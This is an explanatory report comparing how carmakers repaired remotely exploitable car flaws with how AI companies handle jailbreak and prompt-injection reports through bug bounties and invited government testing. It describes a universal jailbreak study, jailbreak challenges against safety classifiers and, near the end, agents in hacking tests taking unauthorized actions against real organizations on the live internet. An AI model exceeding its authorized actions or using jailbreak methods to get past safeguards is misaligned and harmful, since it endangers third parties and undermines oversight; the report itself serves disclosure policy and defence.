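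The attacker could then find the car, unlock it, start it and sound its horn, and on some models use its cameras. The flaw affected nearly every Kia made after 2013, although an attacker could only locate many of the older ones. The attack worked even if the owner had never paid for Kia's connected services. None of the commands involved the brakes or steering, so the danger was theft and stalking, as it had been with BMW's flaw in 2015.

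The researchers had to ask Kia where to send a report, and waited almost three days for an answer. They reported the flaw on June 11, 2024, and Kia replied on June 14 that it was investigating. While they waited, they built a private web page that took over a car using its license plate number, and they sent Kia screenshots. Curry's timeline shows no further reply until August 14, two days after his fourth reminder, when Kia said it had fixed the flaw and was testing the fix. The team checked that the attack no longer worked and published on September 26.

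### Subaru's staff website

*Hacking Subaru* describes how Curry bought his mother a 2023 Subaru on the condition that he could borrow it and try to hack it. He found the company's phone app well protected and, with Shubham Shah, looked for websites that Subaru's staff used. They found the administration site for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service. Anyone who knew an employee's email address could set a new password for that employee, and the pair worked out an address from names on LinkedIn. The site also asked for a second proof of identity, but only in a window laid over the page, which they deleted in their browser.

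They could now start, unlock and locate practically any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could find a customer by last name and ZIP code and read the person's home address, emergency contacts and partial billing details. The site also held a year of each car's locations, accurate to within 5 meters, including about 1,600 for his mother's car. A friend let them unlock her car as a test, and she received no notification.

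| | Kia | Subaru |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | June 11, 2024 | November 20, 2024, just before midnight |
| Company's first reply to the report | Three days later | The next morning |
| Fixed | Confirmed August 14, 2024 | The next afternoon |
| Published | September 26, 2024 | January 23, 2025 |
| Location of the flaw | Website for dealers | Website for employees |

Both companies fixed the flaws on their own servers, so owners had nothing to install. Curry mentions no recall in either case. A recall would have achieved little, and US recall law fits such flaws badly because it covers defects in vehicles and their equipment that create a risk of accidents. A stalker who reads a year of someone's location history doesn't cause an accident, and a staff website is arguably not part of a car.

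### Fast repairs and repeated mistakes

Nine weeks is far shorter than the nearly five years GM needed for the Impala, but the Kia and Subaru repairs are more like the OwnStar repair, because neither company had to update any cars. The repairs show that both companies responded to credible reports, but not that either could have fixed a flaw in the cars themselves as quickly.

Both companies fixed their flaws before Curry published them. He lists no deadline in either timeline, but he had published car flaws before, and anyone at Kia or Subaru who looked him up would have expected him to publish these too.

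Carmakers have improved less at avoiding these flaws. Curry's group had already reported flaws in how Kia's website for owners handled commands to cars, and in 2024 the dealers' site turned out to use much the same design. BroBible's *Hackers Figured Out How To Control Millions Of Kia Cars* quotes him telling Wired that, after two years and much good work by the industry, car web security "still feels really broken". In early 2026 two researchers broke into the servers of two major carmakers and could unlock doors and start engines in several regions of the world. The flaws were beginners' mistakes, which the carmakers have since fixed. According to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*, they included administrator credentials that users could see.

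Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 flaws in automotive software reported between 2022 and 2024 and compared them with those of the previous decade. University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car* reports that flaws have shifted from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it. McRae (2026), in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, reports that more than a third came from external apps, websites and cloud services. Part of the shift may reflect where people look, since testing a website costs much less than taking a car apart. If the trend is real, carmakers will be able to repair more of their flaws as easily as an AI company can repair a gap in the filters on its servers.

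### A Bluetooth flaw in the supply chain

Flaws inside cars still take much longer to repair. In May 2024 the security firm PCA Cyber Security told OpenSynergy, a German software supplier, about four flaws in its Bluetooth software, which several carmakers use. The researchers named the combined attack PerfektBlue and demonstrated it on entertainment systems from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda. An attacker within Bluetooth range who paired a device with the car could run code on the system, and might then track the car, record sound or copy the driver's contacts.

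OpenSynergy's *PerfektBlue* (2025) confirms that the company sent its customers a fix in September 2024, four months after researchers reported the flaws. But CyberScoop's *Researchers identify critical vulnerabilities in automotive Bluetooth systems* reports that some carmakers still had not received it in June 2025. The researchers published their findings in July 2025, fourteen months after their first report, and withheld the name of a fourth affected manufacturer. They praised OpenSynergy's handling of the flaws, and Information Security Buzz quotes them as saying that "the delays came downstream."

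The danger is still in dispute. Volkswagen told the German technology site heise that an attacker would have to be within about seven meters, catch the system in pairing mode and get the driver to approve the connection. It added that nobody could reach the steering, engine or brakes this way. heise's *PerfektBlue* calls that last claim questionable, because earlier attacks on driving functions often began in the entertainment system, as the Jeep attack did. But it also describes a successful attack as quite unlikely, and the researchers' demonstrations went no further than the entertainment units.

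According to heise, owners also generally had to accept the update themselves, and those without a contract for remote updates needed a USB drive or a visit to a workshop. Remote updates did not help a carmaker that was still waiting for its supplier's fix, which is why Help Net Security defended GM's ban on early publication. In PerfektBlue's case, though, the supplier had finished its fix, and the flaws stayed undisclosed for nine more months, which gave slow carmakers more time but left owners unaware of the flaws.

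BYD recently responded to a hack much as carmakers did in 2010 and 2013. After an Australian documentary showed a hack of its Shark 6 pickup, the Chinese company objected that the "hacker" had tapped into the vehicle's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). If BYD is right, the hack was not remote. Carmakers have sometimes used this objection to dismiss researchers who later hacked cars remotely, but BYD may still be right.

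### What Regulation 155 requires

In most of the world outside the United States, a government authority has to approve a new vehicle model before the maker can sell it. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes technical rules for these approvals, and countries adopt them under a 1958 agreement. UNECE adopted its cybersecurity rule, Regulation 155, in 2020. The European Union has applied the rule to new models since July 2022. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the rule applies to all new vehicles in the EU from July 7, 2024, and to new models in Great Britain from June 1, 2026.

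UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets out two stages. A carmaker must first show an authority that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning the procedures its staff use to find, rank and reduce risks to its vehicles. The authority then issues a certificate, valid for up to three years, that lets the carmaker apply for approval of a particular model. The carmaker must submit an exhaustive risk assessment for the model, and the authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle to see whether it has the protections they describe.

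Several of the requirements correspond to problems in the earlier cases:

- The carmaker must watch for new flaws and attacks for as long as any car of the model is in use, including after production ends.
- It must deal with flaws that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe".
- It must show how it manages its dependence on suppliers.
- Its cars must record data that would help investigators analyze an attack.
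- It must consider threats to its servers, such as break-ins over the internet and abuse of access by staff.
- The approval authority must employ people with cybersecurity skills, which NHTSA lacked in 2010.

The carmaker also has to report its monitoring results to the authority at least once a year. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, and the carmaker may then lose approval for the models that depend on it. Losing approval would be a far heavier penalty than the $105 million Fiat Chrysler accepted in 2015, because the carmaker could no longer sell those models.

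However, the rule leaves much to the carmaker's judgment. The carmaker must act within a reasonable time, which UNECE did not define in days, and only on flaws that "require a response". It decides which flaws those are using its own ranking of risks. Alpine used a similar ranking in 2024 when it declined to fix its car radio. A carmaker must respond to a serious flaw whoever finds it, but the regulation does not require a reporting channel for outsiders or protect researchers from lawsuits. It also does not make the carmaker's yearly reports public, so the person who found a flaw cannot check what the company told the authority.

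### Models withdrawn from sale

The rule's clearest effect so far is that carmakers stopped selling some older models in Europe. *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models* (Kaufmann, 2024) lists Volkswagen's small Up and T6.1 van, and the gasoline versions of Porsche's Macan, Boxster and Cayman. Audi, Renault and Smart also planned to drop older models. Volkswagen's brand chief, Thomas Schäfer, said the company would otherwise have had to fit a completely new electronic architecture, which "would simply be too expensive". Mercedes-Benz expected no effect on its range.

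Porsche kept selling the affected cars in other countries. It reported that its 2025 deliveries fell by 13% in Europe outside Germany and by 16% in Germany, which it attributed partly to supply gaps in the two model lines. Managers have to take a rule seriously when it contributes to a drop in sales on that scale.

The withdrawals are weaker evidence that cars became safer. Volkswagen's van was near the end of its life and already had successors, so the rule may have hastened a decision the company would have made soon anyway. UNECE had allowed easier terms for models first approved before July 2024, if the carmaker could show that it could not have developed them under a certified system. The withdrawals did not change cars already on the road. Low production numbers also exempted some versions, including the 718 GT4 RS, according to The Gentleman Racer's *Porsche Phasing Out Macan & 718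 Boxster/Cayman* (2024).

There is even less evidence on flaws reported by outsiders. PerfektBlue's slow repair took place after the rule had begun to apply to carmakers that sell in the EU. It is only limited evidence against the requirement to manage suppliers, because the researchers tested software from 2020 to 2023, much of it probably from cars designed and sold under the old rules, and did not say which companies still lacked the fix in June 2025. The server flaws of early 2026 came about a year and a half after the rule reached all new cars in the EU. If either of those carmakers sells cars there, its certified system had missed some very basic errors.

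### Voluntary guidance in the United States

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, so no authority examines a car's cybersecurity before it goes on sale. NHTSA published recommended cybersecurity practices in 2016 and revised them in 2022. Like UN Regulation 155, they cover risk assessment, monitoring and a plan for responding to incidents. They go further than the UN rule by encouraging carmakers to publish a policy for handling reports from outside researchers. But the practices are voluntary, and a carmaker that ignores them risks a penalty only if a flaw amounts to a safety defect.

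A carmaker that sells the same model in Europe and the United States may give American buyers the protections it had to build for Europe. This doesn't always happen, since Porsche chose to keep selling its older models outside Europe.

### A standing duty compared with a recall

Supporters of a rule like Regulation 155 can argue that a recall comes too late. The Impala is their best example. A recall order would not have given GM the staff and update system it lacked in 2010, but GM would have had to plan for both if it had needed to prove its readiness before selling the car. The Jeep also supports the argument, because Fiat Chrysler at first closed the open port only on newly built cars. Under a rule that covers cars already on the road, the company would have had to fix the older Jeeps too, or be ready to explain to an authority why it considered the risk too low to do so.

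It might have found such a justification, since it did not believe in 2015 that the flaw was a defect. An authority can also be reluctant to use a penalty that would close factories, and a carmaker that knows this can take its time. The penalty is weaker still for a model no longer in production. GlobalAutoRegs describes a request to a UN working group for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, citing Regulation 155 as one example, so even the regulators are unsure how far they can enforce those duties.

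A recall gives owners notice, a free repair and a public record of progress, none of which UN Regulation 155 requires. If the regulation had applied to the Jeep, the authority might have received a yearly report on the repairs, but owners would not have seen that report.

The duty and the recall therefore address different failures, and a country could have both. The duty is better at making carmakers prepare and at dealing with flaws on servers, which recall law hardly covers. The recall is better at getting a particular repair into cars whose maker would prefer to do less. Kia and Subaru acted without a recall, which suggests that a carmaker may need little pressure from a regulator when a fix is cheap and the finder is likely to publish. It is unknown whether the standing duty also speeds up expensive repairs. The best test would compare repair times for similar flaws in Europe and the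 United States, but carmakers report the European figures to the authorities privately.

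## Jailbreak reports and bug bounties at AI companies

An AI company that hosts its own model can often fix a flaw on its servers, as Kia and Subaru did, but many AI companies do not count jailbreaks among the flaws their reporting programs are meant for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude jailbreaks from their public bug bounties, although OpenAI and Anthropic offer selected researchers tens of thousands of dollars for the most dangerous ones.

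### The Ben-Gurion report of 2025

*Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many leading models were still vulnerable to a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. The team, at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, developed it into a universal jailbreak that got nearly all the models they tested to answer almost any question, including questions about crime.

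The team reported the attack through official channels, including bug bounties and direct messages to the companies. According to the paper, several companies never answered, while others replied that their bounties did not cover such flaws and suggested another channel. Ben-Gurion University's *Proceed with Caution* gives a slightly different account, in which one major company did not respond and the others dismissed the jailbreak as non-critical. Both could be true if some smaller companies also ignored the report. Neither account names the companies or quotes their replies, so outsiders cannot check whether any later fixed the problem.

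Fire and colleagues called the responses inadequate. That is fair to say of companies that did not reply, but a company that sends a report to another department may still act on it. The age of the Reddit post is stronger evidence against the companies. They could have found the original method without a report, and it still worked on many of their models months later. The paper does not list those models or say how often the attack succeeded, so it is hard to tell how much the companies had already done.

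The subject matter may also have affected the replies. The university's examples of what the models revealed concern theft, drugs, insider trading and hacking, whereas some companies reserve their strongest filters for rarer and worse dangers. Anthropic (2025) said its Constitutional Classifiers focus narrowly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company with that priority might well consider a jailbreak about shoplifting minor, even if the same method could work on more dangerous topics.

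Lior Rokach, one of the study's leaders, later said in Ben-Gurion University's *Clear and Present Danger* that awareness had grown over the past year and that some companies were now testing their own systems for weaknesses. But he said they were still doing far too little.

### A fix under government pressure

Poireault (2026) reported on July 1, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, which restrict the supply of technology abroad. Anthropic brought Fable 5 and Mythos 5 back with new safeguards, including a classifier in Fable 5 that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

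Anthropic could therefore build a filter against a particular jailbreak once it had a strong reason to. But the filter did not remove the flaw the way closing the Jeep's open port did. If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of success, somebody who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In practice, the company might notice the attempts and close the account. The 99% figure also covers only that jailbreak technique, and an attacker could look for another.

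The case resembles the Jeep recall, in which Fiat Chrysler did more after a regulator became involved. A company can lose customers because of export controls, but not because of an email from a university. The Fable 5 repair is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic, or any other AI company, would treat a jailbreak report without government involvement.

### Reporting rules at 264 AI companies

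The answers the Ben-Gurion team received were consistent with many companies' published rules. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh collected the rules of 264 companies whose products depend heavily on AI. They took the companies from lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine product categories. The companies included the developers of the main models, makers of apps built on them, and firms that sell tools for training models.

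They searched bug bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, which websites use to publish contact details for security reports, for each company's reporting channel. They then checked the company's own website. They found no channel at 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, and the remaining 8% offered little more than an email address.

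The researchers then searched the 168 policies they had found for any mention of AI flaws or AI products. Only 48 companies, 18% of the whole sample, mentioned them. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the sorting, two of them independently labeled 100 passages. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.816 out of a maximum of 1.

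The 36% figure overstates the problem at the leading AI companies. Only 8% of model developers lacked a channel for outside reports, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that many of the companies without a channel are young and have put growth ahead of security procedures. GM was an old company when it received the Impala report in 2010, but it too had no team set up to handle it.

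Even among model developers, only 48% mentioned AI flaws, and the share among other AI companies was 17%. Many of those other companies build their products on somebody else's model, so a researcher who finds a flaw may not know which company to tell, and the company that sells the product may be unable to fix it. Carmakers had the same difficulty with their radio suppliers. Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers whose model they use.

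The table gives the number of times that policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
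| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that exposed data or their own intellectual property. These flaws have clear victims, often the company itself, and security staff dealt with similar ones long before chatbots existed. Companies were much less willing to accept reports about what a model outputs to its user.

Three of the 11 mentions of jailbreaks were favorable, an acceptance rate of 27%. With so few mentions, a single company taking the opposite position would have changed the rate to 18% or 36%. The rate describes written rules, not the share of reported jailbreaks that companies accepted, which nobody outside the companies can calculate.

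A company's written policy can be a poor guide to what it does. The policy of Cursor, an AI coding tool, did not mention AI flaws, yet Cursor had repaired one that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code through its agent. Piao and colleagues classed 115 companies, 44% of the sample, as silent in this way. They classed another 103 companies, or 39%, as restrictive. Of these, 96 had no channel for reports, and only seven had one and expressly refused AI reports.

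The remaining 46 companies had explained how they handled AI flaws. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encouraged reports, though they could still exclude particular types. Eight, including OpenAI, excluded AI problems from their reward programs but offered another way to report them. The researchers finished collecting policies in August 2025, before OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems.

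Piao and colleagues also used archived web pages to trace 205 changes to the policies since 2018. The earliest came in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Updates were rare until 2023. At least twenty companies made changes in 2024, and thirteen of them added AI flaws to the reports they accept, so the industry was moving toward accepting more reports, though jailbreaks mostly remained out of scope.

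The researchers compared the rules with about 320 incidents involving companies in their sample to see whether the rules matched the harm that AI systems do. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for another 15%, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch because the incident database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a chatbot's offensive answer than about a security flaw that a company quietly fixed.

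### The companies' reasons

Piao and colleagues collected companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws of all kinds. The most common, given by eight companies, was that a report showed too little real impact. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the behavior could not be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw.

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing jailbreaks fully "may be completely infeasible".

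Google's first reason is sound if a bounty is meant to protect users from one another. A person who tricks a chatbot into being rude has harmed nobody else. But the reason does not cover a user who wants help with a weapon, since the victims would be people outside the session. Carmakers' objection about physical access failed once researchers attacked cars by radio, whereas Google's is true of every jailbreak, however dangerous, so it can't be used to identify the ones that matter.

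Piao and colleagues argue that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter, so AI may be unusual in how much harm people now expect a software company to prevent. The comparison works for insults and common misinformation, but less well for a model that can give expert help with a dangerous task. AI companies have accepted some responsibility for such help by building filters against it.

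OpenAI has mostly cited the difficulty of fixing model safety problems as its reason for handling them separately. When it opened its original bug bounty, it told researchers to report these problems through a different form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes its explanation that they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI added that investigating them took a lot of specialist research.

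### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI now runs separate bounties for security flaws, safety problems other than jailbreaks, and jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The security bounty covers ordinary software flaws and pays the most. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced that the maximum reward would rise from $20,000 to $100,000. OpenAI raised its payments again in November 2026. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The maximum basic reward stayed at $100,000, but bonuses for well-documented reports and regular contributors can now bring the total to $172,000.

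On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened its safety bounty to the public for problems that could cause real harm but don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Many of these problems concern AI agents, which can browse websites or use other software on a person's behalf. For example, a researcher can report planted text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. The program also accepts reports of leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and of ways to evade account bans.

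OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from this program, such as those that produce rude language or facts anybody could find with a search engine. The company may still pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI explains that the program's goal is to reward bug fixes. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, put the top reward at $7,500, less than a tenth of the basic maximum for a security flaw.

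OpenAI has a private program for the most serious jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that made the model answer all five biological safety questions in a set. The prompt had to work from a new chat without triggering moderation. Applications opened in April and were due to close in June.

In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. It stopped accepting attacks on GPT-5.5 after July 27 and moved on to GPT-5.6 and later models. Researchers still have to apply, describe their experience and sign a nondisclosure agreement. A permanent program is better for researchers, because they no longer have to hope that a new contest will open after they find a jailbreak.

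### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic also handles reports about its code separately from reports about its models. Its public bounty on HackerOne, under rules dated May 7, 2026, covers flaws in infrastructure and software. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but Anthropic takes reports of these by email and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem.

People who want to be paid for a jailbreak must join a separate program. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited applications in August 2024 and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as weapons and cyberattacks. Participants tested safeguards that the company had not yet released. In May 2025, Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 for a short program on an updated system, then moved the participants to another program that tested the safeguards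 on its new Claude Opus 4 model.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a maximum bounty of $35,000. To earn it, a researcher must find a new technique that gets detailed answers to a fixed set of harmful biological questions. Participants need relevant experience and must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

In 2024 Anthropic said it planned to open the program more broadly, but it kept the 2025 program closed to give participants timely feedback, a reasonable concern for a company with few reviewers. Both companies may have another reason for caution, although neither gives it in its announcements. A public reward for making a model explain biological weapons would encourage many strangers to try, and some might keep what they learned.

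Since May 2025 Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media or other public sites, if the jailbreaks concern biological threats. According to the forum post, the company promised to contact successful reporters within seven days but did not explicitly offer them money. This lets people report the kind of evidence that the Ben-Gurion team started from, but only on one subject.

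### Google's AI bounty

Google's bounty program for AI flaws pays up to $20,000, according to the forum post. The largest rewards are for problems in its most important products, such as an attack that makes an AI system take harmful actions or send someone's private emails to a stranger. Google also pays for reports of ways to steal a model's confidential parameters. It does not pay for hallucinations or for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content, even dangerous content.

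In October 2026, Google froze its bug bounty program for open-source software. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) links the freeze to a large number of poorly researched, AI-generated reports, which made real flaws harder to identify. The freeze did not concern jailbreaks, but any program that pays for text anyone can produce in minutes could face the same problem. Anthropic's public rules already require a working demonstration of every flaw and allow the company to close unproven reports written by AI.

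The main programs differ most in whom they admit and how they treat jailbreaks.

| Program | Open to | Pays for jailbreaks | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Public | No | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety | Public | No | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology | Approved applicants | Universal ones | $50,000 |
| Anthropic model safety | Approved applicants | Universal ones | $35,000 |
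| Google AI | Public | No | $20,000 |

### Secrecy and known payouts

The private programs give the companies much control over what participants can publish. OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 biology bounty put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement. A participant who thought the company had ignored a serious jailbreak could not publish the correspondence or describe the finding in general terms without breaking the agreement. The companies have good reason to keep a working method for extracting weapons advice secret, but permanent silence about whether someone found one and whether the company fixed it is harder to justify.

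Anthropic's public bounty is less strict. The company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, and it promises not to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But it asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have written confirmation from the company. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. Its own rules set no deadline for the written confirmation, though they also point researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. GM made a similar demand of car researchers, and in both cases the finder gives up the disclosure deadline that apparently pushed Fiat Chrysler to act.

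Little is known about what the companies have paid for jailbreaks. The clearest figures come from a challenge Anthropic ran to test its Constitutional Classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, and that four teams shared $55,000. One team got through all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, another with a nearly universal one, and the other two with several separate jailbreaks.

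An earlier test used an invited group of 183 people, who spent more than 3,000 hours on it. According to Anthropic, each participant had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it worked on all ten. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first version of the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. A company has to let determined people try to break its filters to learn whether such a figure will hold up, and that knowledge is probably worth more to it than the prize money.

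OpenAI's safety bounty has paid out much less. When the forum post appeared, the program had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the post, the program began in July 2025, some months before its public announcement, so few people may have known about it for much of that time. The post's author thinks strong safeguards are the most likely explanation for the small number of rewarded reports, but adds that OpenAI might also be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and rejects.

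Researchers can also seek payment outside AI companies' own programs. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company was offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaks of models from leading AI companies. Pwn2Own gives car researchers a similar alternative to carmakers' own programs.

### The 50% rule

The forum post criticizes OpenAI for requiring prompt injection attacks to work at least half the time, arguing that a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. The argument is a good one about jailbreaks, but the 50% rule applies to prompt injection, and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this bounty however often they work.

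A better argument against the rule is that it measures how reliable an attack is, which is only part of how much harm it can do. An attacker can plant the same text where thousands of AI agents will read it. If 10,000 agents read the text and it hijacked 1% of them, about 100 users would be harmed. That attack would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold, while one that worked every time on a page with ten visitors would meet it.

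A high threshold for how often an attack must work makes reports easier to check. Suppose an attack used to work half the time and an engineer wants to know whether a fix has stopped it. Five failed attempts in a row are fairly convincing, because they would happen only about 3% of the time if the fix had done nothing. For an attack that used to work once in 100 attempts, the engineer would need about 350 failures in a row to be equally confident. A company can automate these attempts, so the extra work hardly justifies ignoring an attack that could reach thousands of people.

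OpenAI may be more flexible in practice. According to the forum post, the program's terms accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result is serious enough and the researcher can show it was not a fluke. If reviewers follow those terms, the 50% rule mainly serves to discourage weak reports, but it could still discourage a researcher who reads only the announcement.

### Whether a jailbreak needs a discrete fix

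The companies' best argument for excluding jailbreaks is that a bounty pays for a defined flaw that an engineer can repair. A jailbreak often has countless variations, so if a company paid for one wording and blocked it, the finder could change a few words and claim another reward, and the model would be little safer. Traditional software has a milder version of this problem. Anthropic is working on a broad repair for a family of flaws in Claude Code, its programming tool, and warns researchers that it will probably close many new reports of these flaws as duplicates.

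But companies can block the technique behind some jailbreaks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. They can also define in advance what deserves a reward. In their private programs, OpenAI and Anthropic both set fixed lists of questions and pay for methods that work on the whole list. This excludes trivial variations without excluding all jailbreaks, so the lack of a discrete fix cannot be the whole reason for keeping such reports out of the public programs. The work of reading them and the danger of the subject are more plausible reasons.

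A report can also be valuable when no complete fix exists. A carmaker, for example, would want to know about a brake flaw before selling more cars, even if it could not repair the flaw. According to the forum post, an AI company could use evidence of a serious jailbreak to improve later models, or even to suspend the one that has the flaw. OpenAI says it aims to reward bug fixes, which gives little weight to such uses.

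The critics sometimes ask for too much. The forum post proposes paying for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, and eventually for hallucinations, which users could report endlessly. Its author admits that the bounties might make a negligible difference and asks the companies to study whether they do. The post also suggests using AI models to sort reports, which could make wider programs affordable. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to find and reproduce security flaws and test the fixes, though a jailbreak is harder to judge than a crash.

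The complaint about transparency would be cheaper to address. Under the post's proposal, companies would publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, explaining their decisions but leaving out dangerous details. They could do this without paying for more jailbreaks, and researchers such as the Ben-Gurion team would know before they started whether anyone at the company was likely to read their report.

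## Findings by invited testers at AI companies, 2025 and 2026

The Ben-Gurion researchers could not be sure that anyone at an AI company would act on their report. Invited testers have people at the company waiting for their findings, and they usually get far more access than customers do. But the company also has a large say in what the public learns. In 2025 government testers reported flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies published the accounts. In 2026 AI models broke into real organizations' computers during tests, and the models' developers disclosed this between one day and about seven weeks after they found out.

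### Government testers in 2025

Testers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked under voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and uses software on a person's behalf. CAISI got early access and attacked the product after its release in July. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites.

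CAISI's staff at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They kept working and found an attack that succeeded about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, about as fast as Subaru fixed its staff website. An outsider with less time might have given up, or reported flaws that OpenAI would have rated as harmless. But these were partly ordinary software flaws, which OpenAI's public bounty already covered, so the quick repair is weak evidence of how the company treats jailbreaks.

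From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by looking for jailbreaks. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal guidance on what counted as misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Such a ban could have ended an ordinary outsider's research.

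The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by training its filters further or changing how it enforced its rules. It did not say how long these fixes took or whether it acted on every report.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both institutes, which got early versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, design documents, details of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. They found flaws both before and after release, though Anthropic did not say how many or how long repairs took. It patched some flaws individually, but after the testers found one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. OpenAI has kept jailbreaks out of its public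 bounties partly because many lack a discrete fix, but Anthropic improved its design in response to a report that a discrete fix could not resolve.

UK AISI's jailbreak reports led to regular meetings with OpenAI's technical staff, while the Ben-Gurion team's report of a universal jailbreak had met mostly with silence or referrals. UK AISI had been invited to test. Its findings also concerned biological weapons, which the companies treat as one of the worst dangers, and its staff could see enough of the system to explain what had gone wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that this access had exposed some failures that malicious users would find much harder to discover, whereas the Ben-Gurion attack had started from a public Reddit post.

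Both companies published their accounts on September 12, 2025. UK AISI and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. The institutes would probably have objected to a false claim, so OpenAI's report of a one-day repair is likely to be accurate. But the companies chose which flaws to describe, so readers of the posts would not know if either had declined to fix one.

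### Wider testing in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported in May that the US Commerce Department had signed agreements with three more companies, Google, Microsoft and xAI, to evaluate their most powerful models before release.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version. According to The Decoder, the public version still documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving. Company approval did not keep out all unfavorable findings, but readers can't tell what else the private reports contained.

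UK AISI published an account of an incident that was partly its own mistake. In late July 2026, it ran hacking tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and deliberately gave them internet access. In 19 instances, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organizations. The attempts failed, according to UK AISI's incident report, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

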